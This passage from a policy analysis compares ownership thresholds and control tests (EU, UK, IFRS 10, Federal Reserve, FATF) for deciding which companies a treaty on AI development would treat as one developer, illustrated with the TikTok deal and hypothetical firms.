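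On 23 September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would run for another two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally extend the suspension of the affiliates rule until 9 November, the day before the rule was due back, when its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect. The suspension now ends on 10 January 2027.

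The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes a bargain in which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The Bureau has given no substantive reason for the extension. China extended several of its own suspensions on the same day, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports a later announcement that extends the pause on some Chinese controls to 27 January 2027, so the two sides' dates no longer match exactly.

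The Bureau officially justified the rule on national security grounds, and nothing in the suspension notices suggests that it later judged the danger to be smaller. The government suspended the rule because the other side valued the suspension.

Part of that value may have come from the rule being automatic, since a bright line saves regulators as much work in lifting a restriction as in imposing one. The rule covered an unknown number of companies, and a single notice could release them all. Taking companies off the Entity List by name is slower, because the interagency committee in charge adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. The Bureau also didn't have to invite comments before suspending the rule.

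The Treasury's rule, which has the same 50 percent threshold, stayed in force throughout. That suggests the weakness lies less in fixed thresholds than in where a government puts them. An AI agreement that let each state set its ownership threshold by regulation would be open to the same kind of deal. Two large states could agree to stop counting each other's subsidiaries in return for a tariff concession, and the other parties might not know until the deal was announced. Writing the threshold into the treaty and requiring all parties to consent before it is suspended would make such a deal harder, though a state could still stop enforcing the clause.

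The Bureau chose a different test for AI computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises a rule released on 16 November 2026 and due to take effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply certain advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company more than a set amount of computing power, if that company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or certain other places. A Chinese developer that rents chips through a subsidiary in Singapore would fall under this rule even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The summary gives no ownership percentage for the test, which is easier to apply to a group with an obvious parent than to a company with two equal owners.

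### TikTok and 19.9 percent

U.S. Congress' *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) sets a lower ownership threshold. Congress passed it to force the sale of TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, because American politicians feared that the Chinese government could use the app to obtain data or influence users. The act names both TikTok and ByteDance. It treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if the company is based in or organised under the laws of an adversary country, if persons from such a country together own at least 20 percent of it directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to the direction or control of such a person.

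When the TikTok deal closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of a new American joint venture, and other investors held the remaining 80.1 percent. The cloud company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX hold 15 percent each, according to Fox Business' *TikTok avoids US ban by finalizing historic Trump-backed American majority ownership deal* (2026). According to TechChannel News' *ByteDance partners Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX to run TikTok's US app*, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took 30.1 percent, and ByteDance may appoint one of the seven directors. The remaining 5 percent of the venture is left for others.

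The threshold did force a large concession, as ByteDance went from owner to 19.9 percent holder. In 2023 the company had offered to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code, a plan known as Project Texas, but Congress passed the law anyway. Fortune (2026) observes that the joint venture largely follows the same plan and that the key difference is ownership.

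Going from 20 percent to 19.9 percent cost ByteDance little, however. Jacobs reports in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban* that Vice President JD Vance valued the venture at about $14 billion. At that price, the difference is worth about $14 million. ByteDance's influence over the venture is very unlikely to differ noticeably between the two figures.

The statute adds up the stakes of all persons from adversary countries, so if another investor turned out to be a Chinese person with 0.1 percent, that stake and ByteDance's 19.9 percent would total 20 percent. Someone therefore has to check who is behind every other investor in the venture, including the funds that make up the 30.1 percent, and check again when any of them sells.

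The law also required more than staying under 20 percent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, a sale qualifies only if the President determines that it ends the adversary's control and rules out any operational relationship with the former affiliates. The statute gives cooperation on a content recommendation algorithm as an example of such a relationship. Yet Jacobs reports that ByteDance will lease its algorithm to the joint venture, which will retrain it on American data. Whether this counts as cooperation is arguable. The President has approved the deal, and the case shows that a statute with a precise percentage can still leave much to one official's judgement.

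An AI developer could make a similar arrangement. Suppose Tarn has to give up Wick. It sells all but 19.9 percent and licenses Wick the weights of its latest model, on terms that require Tarn to provide regular updates. The share register would show that the two have separated, but Wick would still depend on Tarn for its main product.

### Choosing the number

Suppose Wick's founder owns 26 percent of the company, Tarn owns 24.9 percent, the cloud provider that rents chips to Wick owns 19.9 percent, a state investment fund owns 12 percent, and an index-fund manager owns 8 percent. Employees with tiny holdings own the other 9.2 percent. Which of these shareholders an ownership rule covers depends heavily on the threshold.

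| Threshold | Who meets it | What the result gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nobody | Wick stands alone, although the founder and Tarn together hold 50.9% |
| 25% | The founder | Tarn falls short by 0.1 of a point |
| 20% | The founder and Tarn | The cloud provider falls short by 0.1 of a point, though Wick may depend on its chips |
| 10% | The founder, Tarn, the cloud provider and the state fund | The state fund counts even if it never tries to influence Wick |

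At most two shareholders can each own 50 percent or more of a company, four can own 25 percent, five can own 20 percent, and ten can own 10 percent. With a 50 percent threshold, nearly every company has one parent or none, so corporate groups rarely overlap. With a 10 percent threshold, a company can have many "parents", and each may hold similar stakes in the company's competitors.

The ownership threshold should therefore depend on the consequence of crossing it. If crossing it merges two companies into one developer, with a shared licence and shared liability, 50 percent is the safer figure, and other tests can catch minority owners who control a company. If the company only has to name the shareholder to the regulator, the threshold can be far lower, because wrongly including a shareholder just adds a line to a form. New York's 5 percent filing requirement for privately held developers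 and the 25 percent threshold many countries use to identify beneficial owners are both consistent with this approach, although 25 percent seems high for a disclosure rule. The TikTok law's 20 percent threshold falls in between and carried a severe consequence, which is part of the reason Congress combined it with a test of direction or control.

Index-fund managers raise the same problem as a pension fund that holds stakes in four rival laboratories, but on a larger scale. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the 500 largest on the American stock market, roughly in proportion to their size. The biggest managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, therefore hold several percent of most large listed American companies, among them Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which compete in AI. Economists call such holdings in competing companies common ownership. Under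 a 5 percent ownership threshold, much of the industry could count as a single developer.

Raising the threshold to 10 percent helps, but some managers would still be close to it and could accidentally cross it without buying more shares. Say a manager holds 99 of a developer's 1,000 shares, or 9.9 percent. The developer buys back 20 shares from other investors and cancels them, so the manager now holds 99 of 980, or 10.1 percent. If the manager held a similar stake in a second developer, the buyback alone could make the two developers affiliates.

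An exemption for passive investors would deal with most of this. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies notify the American government of large acquisitions, already exempts purchases of up to 10 percent made solely for investment. An AI agreement could similarly exempt shareholders below some higher percentage who appoint no directors, have no veto and see no confidential technical information. The exemption can't require them never to vote, because index-fund managers do vote their shares, usually on matters such as pay and the election of directors. It also needs the condition about information, because a shareholder with seats on two rival developers' boards could pass research from one to the other without controlling either.

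If a test is meant to identify who can direct a developer, the ownership threshold should apply to a fund manager's total holdings across all its funds. One firm may manage hundreds of funds that each own a fraction of a percent of the developer, and a threshold applied to each fund separately would miss a manager that votes all the shares together. Applying the threshold to the manager does count shares whose economic benefit belongs to millions of savers, but voting power matters more than economic benefit for this kind of test.

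### What a fixed line buys

The main argument for percentages is certainty. This matters a great deal in a treaty, because each party's courts may interpret "control" differently, while 50 percent means nearly the same thing everywhere. Shares that carry extra votes complicate the calculation, but the treaty can specify whether the percentage refers to shares or votes.

A shared threshold also saves money. The Bureau chose 50 percent partly because exporters were already screening their customers against the Treasury's rule, and commercial vendors already sold the analysis. A different figure would have required a second set of checks. The Bureau estimated that suspending the rule would save only 245 licence applications in a year. Most of the burden lay in finding out who owned whom, which the Bureau accepted would be harder for privately held companies. An AI agreement would probably require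 less work per state, because there are far fewer companies to screen, but many leading developers are private.

Certainty also helps a holder that wants to stop just short of the line, as ByteDance did. If the rule counts only current holdings, Tarn could avoid it by selling 0.1 percent of Wick the week before a training run and buying it back afterwards. New York's five-year history of owners is one remedy. Another is to keep treating two companies as affiliates for a fixed period after a stake falls below the line, unless the seller shows that it has given up its influence.

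Neither American agency relies on its ownership threshold alone. OFAC warns people to be cautious about companies in which blocked persons hold a significant stake below 50 percent, or which they control by other means, because it may sanction those companies later. In 2014 a few of its programmes, including those for Cuba and Sudan, covered a broader class of companies on the basis of ownership or control. The Bureau kept the power to list an affiliate below 50 percent by name, told exporters to treat shared board members as a warning sign, and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. It also lets an affiliate above the threshold ask for an exclusion if it poses no significant risk of passing goods to its owner.

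A treaty could copy both kinds of correction, but it would need to decide who makes them. In the American system, one government sets the ownership threshold and grants the exceptions. In a treaty among thirty states, each with its own developers to protect, the power to exclude an affiliate could be used to do favours, so any exclusion would need written reasons that the other parties could challenge.

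A percentage threshold, however low, does not measure how much control a shareholder has when other shareholders don't vote. If Wick were a listed company whose small investors seldom voted, Tarn's 24.9 percent would be a majority at any meeting where shareholders, including Tarn, cast less than 49.8 percent of the votes.

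## Effective control without majority ownership

To treat Tarn as Wick's controller with a 24.9 percent stake, a regulator would have to look beyond shareholdings to how Wick makes its decisions. Merger authorities, accountants and bank supervisors already do this, using different tests. The tests mostly agree about majority owners but differ on how to treat vetoes, loans and supply contracts, which matter a great deal for a company that needs outside money and chips from other companies.

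### Decisive influence in EU merger law

EU merger law applies when someone gains control of a company, and it defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. According to the European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), this possibility must be effective, but officials don't have to show that anyone has used the influence or intends to. Control can come from rights, contracts or any other means.

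Officials judge control by votes rather than capital, so an investor with most of the capital but a minority of the votes doesn't normally have control, while a minority shareholder who can appoint more than half of the board does. When small investors hold most of the shares, officials check how many votes shareholders cast at past meetings and whether other large shareholders have business or family ties to the largest one. If a minority shareholder is likely to have a stable majority of the votes cast, the Commission treats it as the sole controller. Tarn's 24.9 percent could therefore give it control if Wick's small investors seldom vote.

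A veto can also confer decisive influence. The Commission distinguishes vetoes over strategy from those that protect an investor's money, such as a right to block a change to the company's statutes, a capital increase or the company's winding-up. A veto over the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers usually goes beyond this ordinary protection, and one such right may be enough to confer decisive influence. Where technology is a key feature of the business, a veto over the choice of technology may also count. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a veto over which models it trains.

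Merger law treats a shareholder with only negative control, the power to block decisions, as a controller because it can produce a deadlock. Copying this rule into a licensing treaty would cause trouble. Suppose a charity owns 10 percent of a developer, Wick, and must approve its budget and every new training run, a right it obtained to stop dangerous runs. The charity would probably have decisive influence, so the treaty would make it liable for Wick's breaches. This would penalize the charity for having the power to stop dangerous runs. It would be better to require developers to disclose such vetoes and to limit shared liability to those who can make a developer start a training run.

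Two investors control a company jointly if each can block its strategic decisions. Three investors with a third each do not have joint control if a simple majority decides, because any two can outvote the other and alliances may shift. The Commission also accepts that a majority owner may have to share control with a smaller owner that has the know-how. This could apply to a laboratory whose researchers own 30 percent through their own company while a fund without technical staff owns the rest.

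DLA Piper's *Competition Commission releases draft guidelines on minority protections* (2025) reports that South Africa's draft treats rights that purely protect a financial interest as the EU does. The International Chamber of Commerce (2025) recommends that every jurisdiction define control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over senior appointments, operations, annual budgets or strategic investments. But the European Commission warns that "control" may have a different meaning in tax, aviation or media law. A treaty would need its own definition even if it borrowed the phrase "decisive influence".

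### Three levels in the United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority recognises three levels of control in its merger guidance of December 2025. A controlling interest is generally more than 50 percent of the votes. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority of all votes, for instance by casting more than half of the votes at its shareholder meetings. Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to influence strategic matters such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers.

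A holding above 25 percent of the votes is likely to confer material influence, because it generally allows the holder to block special resolutions, which UK companies often need for major decisions. Between 15 and 25 percent, the CMA usually looks for additional factors, and below 15 percent it has rarely found material influence. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) gives two examples from the middle band, the broadcaster BSkyB's 17.9 percent of its rival ITV and Amazon's stake of about 16 percent in the delivery company Deliveroo. Turnout also matters, because a 17.9 percent holder has more than a quarter of the votes cast at any meeting where shareholders cast fewer than 71.6 percent of all votes.

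The extra factor may be a board seat, although the right to appoint one director is unlikely to be enough alone. It may also be expertise, because the CMA considers whether other shareholders would defer to an investor who knows the industry. Tarn's 24.9 percent stake in Wick would therefore carry more weight than the same stake held by a pension fund.

This flexibility creates uncertainty. The CMA describes no bright line between the factors that suggest material influence and those that suggest de facto control. When it consulted on the new guidance, the law firm Clifford Chance complained that the draft left unclear when a stake below 15 percent would matter. Respondents overall welcomed the clarifications, according to the CMA's *Summary of responses*. The tests themselves are in legislation, though, and the law firm Ashurst reports that in October 2025 the government announced a consultation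 on changes to make them more certain.

A vague threshold does limited harm in merger law, because a finding of material influence only lets the CMA examine the deal, and the CMA must still show that competition would suffer before it can block anything. In a licensing agreement, the finding would itself impose duties. Several shareholders can also have material influence over one company at once, even when somebody else owns most of it, so using the test to group companies would treat rivals as one developer. The test would work better as a trigger for notifying the regulator. The CMA can treat each step up, from material influence to de facto control to a controlling interest, as a new merger, and a licensing authority could likewise require a new notice at each step.

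### The accounting test

Accountants need to know which companies belong in a parent's consolidated accounts. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), known as IFRS 10, an investor controls a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has power, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that most affect the company's returns.
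- It has exposure, or rights, to variable returns, meaning returns that rise or fall with the company's performance.
- It can use its power to affect those returns.

The standard's worked examples are more precise than anything in the merger guidance. An investor with 48 percent of the votes has power if thousands of others hold no more than 1 percent each and have no arrangement to consult one another. An investor with 45 percent doesn't have power if two others hold 26 percent each, because those two could stop it by cooperating. An investor with 35 percent doesn't have power if shareholders usually cast 75 percent of the votes, because it would need more than 37.5 percent for a majority. An investor with 40 percent has power if a shareholder agreement also lets it appoint and remove the managers and set their pay, even if it has never used that right.

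When the evidence is unclear, IFRS 10 treats the investor as not in control. This rule helps companies and makes the test easy to apply consistently, but in a treaty it would reward developers for keeping their arrangements unclear.

The test is attractive for a treaty because auditors already check how companies apply it. It also requires accountants to attribute an agent's decision-making rights to the person the agent acts for, which in principle covers control through nominees. But three features of the test suit investors better than regulators.

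Under IFRS 10, a person who directs a developer without any stake in its results is not its controller. The standard defines returns broadly, including cost savings and access to scarce know-how, but a founder who gave away all her shares and kept the right to choose the board might still not count as a controller. IFRS 10 also requires investment entities, such as many funds, to value their subsidiaries instead of consolidating them. Consolidation needs a parent company, so it would not link Tarn Research and Tarn Compute if the woman in the Tarn example owned both directly. Consolidation is therefore good evidence that two companies belong together, but its absence is only weak evidence that they don't.

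### Arrangements that separate control from ownership

Dual-class shares are the simplest of these arrangements. The founder described earlier, with 10 percent of the shares and 53 percent of the votes, would not be covered by a rule that counts only shares, but the EU, UK and accounting tests would all take her votes into account. Under EU law, a requirement for independent directors doesn't change the result as long as the shareholders choose the board.

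A golden share is a special share, often held by a state, that carries a veto or a board seat out of proportion to its size. Britain kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Whether a golden share meets a control test depends on the rights it carries. Under EU law, a veto over the company's business plan could confer control, but a veto over its sale would not.

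The tests differ more sharply on dependence on one financier or supplier. Suppose a cloud company lends Wick money and rents it nearly all the chips Wick uses. Under IFRS 10, this dependence alone does not give the cloud company power over Wick. The European Commission accepts that long-term supply agreements or supplier credit can confer control in exceptional circumstances, if structural links reinforce them. The CMA goes furthest. It may find material influence where a lender could withdraw a loan, or a supplier could withdraw an important input, unless the company followed a particular policy. It considered the supply of computing power when it examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. But a UK tribunal has held that dependence is not enough unless it lets the supplier influence strategic decisions.

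The CMA's approach is better on the merits, with the tribunal's condition added. A developer that can't train without one supplier's consent is in a weak position, but the supplier may only want to be paid. Evidence of control would be a threat from the supplier, a consent clause, or a history of changes the developer made at the supplier's request.

Contracts can also replace ownership. China restricts foreign ownership in industries such as internet services, so a Chinese firm that wants foreign capital often uses a variable interest entity, a company that another one controls through contracts instead of shares. In the usual structure, foreign investors buy shares in a company registered offshore, often in the Cayman Islands. That company owns a subsidiary in China. The founders or other Chinese citizens own the variable interest entity, an operating company that holds the restricted licences.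 The operating company pays the subsidiary for services, and its owners give the subsidiary their voting rights, an option to buy their shares and a pledge over those shares. Alibaba and Tencent have both used such structures.

An ownership rule that started from the offshore company would stop at the subsidiary and miss the company holding the licences. The accounting test can cover that company because it recognises power that comes from contracts. EU merger law can too, if the contracts confer control over management and resources for a very long time. Officials have accepted terms of eight years and of 10 to 15 years, but not of three. If the founders refused to honour the contracts, the offshore company would depend on Chinese courts to enforce them, so its control is only as effective as that remedy. A treaty would do well to treat both the offshore company and the founders as possible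 controllers.

### The Federal Reserve's sliding scale

US banking law defines control using both fixed thresholds and judgment. A company that controls a bank is subject to supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and faces limits on its other business. A company has control if it holds 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares, chooses most of the directors, or exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies. Congress added the last test in 1970, according to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), because investors could structure a deal below the fixed thresholds and still direct a bank.

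The Federal Reserve read "controlling influence" broadly, accepting that a company could have it without prevailing on every issue. One court referred to "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". Investors with stakes below 25 percent often could not tell whether the Federal Reserve would treat them as having control, and many signed promises to stay passive. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* (2020) calls the result a patchwork.

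The 2020 rule replaced much of the guesswork with presumptions of control. As an investor's voting stake grows, the limits on its other ties to the company tighten. The table condenses the Federal Reserve's chart, which Morrison Foerster reprints. An investor that exceeds any limit in its column is presumed to control the company.

| Tie to the company | Under 5% of votes | 5–9.99% | 10–14.99% | 15–24.99% |
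|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | Under half | Under a quarter | Under a quarter | Under a quarter |
| Chair of the board | No limit | No limit | No limit | Not allowed |
| Business with the investor, as a share of the company's revenue or expenses | No limit | Under 10% | Under 5% | Under 2% |
| Investor's people in senior management | No limit | One, but not the chief executive | One, but not the chief executive | None |
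| Contractual powers | No management agreement | No right that significantly restricts the company's discretion | Same | Same |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), an investor is presumed to control a company if it controls at least a third of the company's total equity or consolidates the company under American accounting rules. An investor with less than 10 percent of every class of voting securities is presumed not to control the company, unless a presumption of control applies.

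One presumption treats a company as still in control if it has 15 percent of the votes and, within the past two years, held 25 percent or chose most of the directors. It does not apply if an unrelated holder has at least half of every class of votes. Under a rule like this, ByteDance would probably count as controlling the American TikTok venture, where it kept 19.9 percent and no other investor has a majority. The presumption already uses the kind of fixed period suggested earlier for stakes that fall below a threshold.

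The Federal Reserve can still find control based on facts beyond those in the table, though it doesn't generally expect to do so when no presumption applies. A company that disputes a preliminary finding may likewise submit written evidence about its relationships, including copies of agreements, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). If the company loses, the Federal Reserve can order it to end the relationship or apply for permission to keep it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in February 2026.

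Some commenters thought the rule's thresholds were too low to amount to "actual control" and warned that they would discourage investment, including by banks in technology start-ups. Others feared that written presumptions would let investors gain influence without supervision. The second objection applies strongly to AI. A state with a 1 percent golden share falls in the first column, where a veto over strategy triggers no presumption of control unless it amounts to a management agreement. A treaty would need to count vetoes and appointment rights toward control regardless of the size of the stake.

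The limits on business dealings would also need new numbers. Renting chips can be one of an AI developer's largest costs, so almost any cloud provider with a 15 percent stake would account for more than 2 percent of its customer's expenses. The existing limits make sense for banks because Congress wanted to keep banking separate from other commerce. For AI developers, a better test would cover exclusive supply or a right to suspend supply.

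The structure is still the best model for a treaty because lawyers can know in advance which combinations are risky, and the company, which holds the documents, must explain any unusual arrangement.

### One company under four tests

Suppose Wick has the same shareholders as before, each with less than 50 percent, and each share has one vote. Tarn also appoints two of Wick's seven directors, and Wick needs Tarn's approval for its budget and its choice of chief executive. The cloud provider rents Wick nearly all of its chips under a long contract that it can suspend. The state fund has a special share that lets it block a sale of the company.

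| Holder | EU decisive influence | UK material influence | IFRS 10 control | Federal Reserve approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, 26% | No, without other rights | Likely, as she can block special resolutions | No | Yes, if the 25% rule applied to individuals |
| Tarn, 24.9% | Yes, through its vetoes | Yes | No | Presumed, because of its vetoes and 29% of the board |
| Cloud provider, 19.9% | Only in exceptional circumstances | Likely, if it can use the contract to steer Wick | No | Presumed, because of its business with Wick |
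| State fund, 12% | No | Arguable | No | Depends on how far the veto restricts Wick |
| Index-fund manager, 8% | No | Unlikely | No | Presumed not to control |

Now suppose the founder signs an agreement to vote as Tarn tells her. Tarn then commands 50.9 percent of the votes. It has sole control under EU law, at least de facto control in the UK, and power under IFRS 10. Because it also shares in Wick's profits, it would have to consolidate Wick in its accounts. The share register hasn't changed, so a regulator would know about the shift only if Tarn or the founder had to disclose the agreement.

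### Officials who could give the orders

English courts have had to apply an open-ended control test to the awkward case of a head of state. Britain's 2019 Russia sanctions regulations freeze the assets of listed people and of the companies they own or control. A company is covered if a listed person holds more than half of its shares or votes, or has the right to appoint most of its board. The person also has control if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, get the company's affairs run as they wish, in most cases or in significant respects, by any means.

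In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), two Russian banks sued the businessman Boris Mints and others, who argued that sanctions barred the case from continuing. Russia's central bank owned almost all of National Bank Trust, and both President Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, were on the British sanctions list. The Court of Appeal let the claim proceed for other reasons, so its remarks on control were not binding, but it read the sanctions regulation as covering control through political office. It recognised that Putin might then count as controlling every company in Russia, and thought the government should amend the wording if it disliked that result.

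A month later the High Court took a narrower view in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa* (2023). Litasco, a Swiss trading company in the Russian oil group Lukoil, was suing for unpaid debts, and the defence argued that Putin controlled it. The judge held that the regulation concerns influence a listed person already has over a company's affairs, so it was not enough that Putin could bring a company under his control if he wished.

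*Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024) concerned Russian banks in liquidation with claims in an English bankruptcy. The High Court distinguished legal from factual control, and present from potential control. It looked for evidence about the particular banks instead of relying on Putin's general power, and found that neither he nor Nabiullina controlled them.

In guidance issued in November 2023, the government had said that it does not generally regard listed officials as controlling the public bodies they lead, and that it does not presume a private company is under an official's control merely because it operates in Russia. The guidance eased the practical problem, but courts don't have to follow it, and the judge in *Hellard* still had to interpret the regulation's wide wording.

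Distinguishing power that someone already has from power they could acquire reconciles *Litasco* with the EU rule that control need not be exercised. A shareholder with enough votes to replace the board has control, even if she never attends a meeting. Someone who could get those votes by buying shares or using the police does not yet have it. The Commission draws a similar line for share options, which don't normally confer sole control unless binding agreements mean that the holder will soon exercise them. A treaty should include this distinction in its definition, because parties in English cases spent years arguing about it in court.

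### Companies with the same state owner

Control is harder to assess under state ownership, because the state may hold real shareholder rights as well as the general power that troubled the English courts. Under recital 22 of the EU merger regulation, public-sector companies are grouped together if they form an economic unit with an independent power of decision, whoever holds their capital. Two companies with the same state owner can therefore count as separate. The Commission also disregards powers that a state uses as a public authority to protect the public interest, if they neither aim to give the state decisive influence over the company nor have that effect.

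The leading example is the Commission's 2016 decision on EDF, the French electricity company, and China General Nuclear (CGN), which planned to build nuclear power stations together in Britain. The Commission found that CGN was not independent of Central SASAC, the body that holds the Chinese state's shares in its largest companies, so it counted the revenue of other state-owned energy companies under Central SASAC along with CGN's. This brought the deal within the Commission's jurisdiction, and the Commission then approved it.

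An AI agreement that applied the same reasoning to state-owned laboratories could treat them as a single covered developer. It wouldn't treat every developer in China as one entity, because Alibaba and ByteDance are not state-owned. Only a test as broad as the reading in *Mints* would do that.

If a treaty treated every state laboratory as a separate developer and gave each an allowance of computing power, a government could set up ten laboratories, collect ten allowances and direct the work from one ministry. A workable compromise is to presume that two developers majority-owned by the same state are one, and let the state prove otherwise. It would have to show that different people choose each laboratory's managers and approve its budget and training plans, and that the laboratories don't pool chips or exchange model weights. The state should bear the burden of proof because its own ministries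 hold the evidence.

The presumption should apply when adding up computing power, but not automatically when imposing penalties. Otherwise a breach at one university laboratory could lead to the suspension of every state developer in the country, and few governments with several such developers would sign the treaty.

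## Beneficial ownership under anti-money-laundering standards

Before a regulator can presume that two laboratories have the same controller, it has to identify who ultimately owns or controls each one. Banks and company registries already do this to prevent money laundering, and nearly every government has accepted the same definition of a beneficial owner. That definition is much less useful for deciding which companies belong to the same group.

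### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. Its Recommendations are not a treaty, but some 200 countries and territories have committed to them through FATF or its network of regional bodies. Assessors from other countries grade each country or territory in a "mutual evaluation", and FATF publishes lists of the countries with the worst failings.

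Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons, and Recommendation 25 covers trusts. FATF tightened the first in March 2022 and the second in February 2023. According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), countries must now ensure that authorities can quickly get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about a company's beneficial owners. Information is adequate if it is enough to identify the owners and how they own or control the company, and accurate if somebody has verified it. Countries must also consider the risks from foreign companies that have sufficient links to the country. For an AI agreement, this might include a company registered abroad that rents chips locally.

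### Owner, controller, senior manager

FATF's method has three steps. The authorities first look at ownership. A country may set a threshold of no more than 25 percent, and anyone whose direct and indirect holdings reach it is a beneficial owner. The authorities then look for people who control the company by other means, such as extra votes, a right to appoint most of the senior managers, the terms of a loan, or close personal ties. If they find nobody in either step, they record the senior managing official, usually the chief executive.

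Suppose an AI company called Cairn has four shareholders with 24 percent each: two co-founders, an investor and a shipping magnate. Employees own the remaining 4 percent. Nobody reaches the 25 percent threshold, so identifying Cairn's beneficial owners depends on what else the authorities know.

| What the authorities know about Cairn | Whom they record |
|---|---|
| Four people hold 24% each, and nothing more | The chief executive, as senior manager |
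| The co-founders have agreed to vote together | Both co-founders, if the country combines their 48% |
| The magnate has made a loan that he can convert into voting shares, which would take him to 40% | The magnate, if the country counts convertible debt |
| The investor can appoint most of the senior managers | The investor |
| The investor can appoint one senior manager | Nobody on that ground |

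Only the first row relies on the share register. The others depend on a voting agreement, a loan contract or a shareholder agreement, and Cairn may not hold copies of all of them. A private understanding between the co-founders might not be written down.

The fallback lets every company supply a name, which is convenient for a registry but risky for a licensing authority. Under FATF's definition, the senior manager is not a beneficial owner, and the entry only records that the search found none. If Cairn's file named its chief executive, an official might reasonably think the question of control was settled when it was still open. In such cases, a treaty could require the developer to certify that no other person controls it and penalize false certification.

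FATF's rules differ slightly on when to look for control by other means. A bank checking a customer looks for it only if no owner reaches the threshold or if the bank doubts that the recorded owner is the real one. Recommendation 24 requires countries to make information available on both owners and controllers. A treaty should follow Recommendation 24, because a company with a 30 percent owner can still take its instructions from someone else.

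FATF accepts that a lower threshold gives the authorities more information but also more people to identify. The extra work is a serious burden for a registry with millions of companies, but an authority that licenses a few dozen developers would have little of it.

### Nominees, bearer shares and trusts

The revised Recommendation 24 lets countries choose how to regulate nominee shareholders and directors. Countries can require nominees to disclose their status, and the person they act for, to the company and the registry. They can license nominees and have a public body keep the names of the people they act for. Or they can ban nominees and enforce the ban.

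Foreign owners often use nominee directors lawfully in Singapore, because a company there must have a director who ordinarily lives in the country. Mondaq's *Singapore Approves Changes To Regime For CSPs And Nominee Directors And Shareholders* explains that, under a law passed in 2024, a person may act as a nominee director by way of business only if a registered corporate service provider arranged the appointment and judged the person fit and proper. Breaking the rule carries a fine of up to S$10,000.

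Rules like this work best on professionals, who have a business to lose. They are weak against what FATF calls informal nominees, such as relatives and close associates. FATF concedes that control through personal ties is harder to detect and will matter less in the routine work of a registry. In the earlier example, the lawyer who bought Wick for Tarn's barred founder would have to declare himself a nominee. If he kept quiet, the regulator would need other evidence, perhaps of where the purchase money came from.

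Bearer shares belong to whoever holds the paper certificate, so no share register records the owner. Countries must now prohibit new ones and either convert existing ones into registered shares or have a regulated institution hold the certificates. An AI agreement could refuse a licence to any developer with bearer shares in its chain of ownership.

The rule for trusts is stricter than the rule for companies in one respect, because it has no percentage threshold. Under Recommendation 25, a trustee must know the identity of the settlor (who set up the trust), the other trustees, the beneficiaries, any protector (who can usually overrule or replace the trustee) and anyone else with ultimate control. If the woman who controls Tarn Holdings is the settlor or protector of her trust, the trustee's records should name her even if she is not entitled to any of its money.

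A regulator still has to get those records from the trustee, who may be abroad. Recommendation 25 does not oblige countries to put trusts in a central register. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024) stresses international cooperation for this reason. A licensing authority could avoid much of the delay in getting the trustee's records by requiring the developer to submit them with its application, since the developer wants the licence.

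### A central register or something else

Recommendation 24 requires at least two sources of information about a company's beneficial owners. The company must hold the information itself, and the country must have either a register run by a public body or an alternative that gives the authorities equally efficient access. Countries add other sources, such as stock exchange filings, where the risk justifies it. FATF says it found in its evaluations that combined sources are more effective than any single one, because officials can check one against another.

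The usual alternative to a register relies on banks, which must identify the owners of their corporate customers anyway. This saves companies a filing, and banks have a reason to check what they are told. But an official has to know which bank to ask, and a company that has not opened an account in the country leaves no record there. A register also lets officials search by person. A regulator that has barred someone from the industry needs to find every company that person owns, and asking hundreds of banks would be a poor way to do that.

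Singapore uses a register of company controllers, as International Investment's *Singapore companies must now register their controllers with regulator* describes. Since 2020, companies have had to report their controllers to the corporate regulator, ACRA, and to report changes within two business days. Other public agencies can consult the register, but the public can't.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

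A 2018 EU directive opened member states' beneficial ownership registers to the public. In November 2022, in a case about Luxembourg's register, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision because public access interfered too seriously with the owners' privacy. Several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards. The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in seeing the data, and a 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to set up access on that basis.

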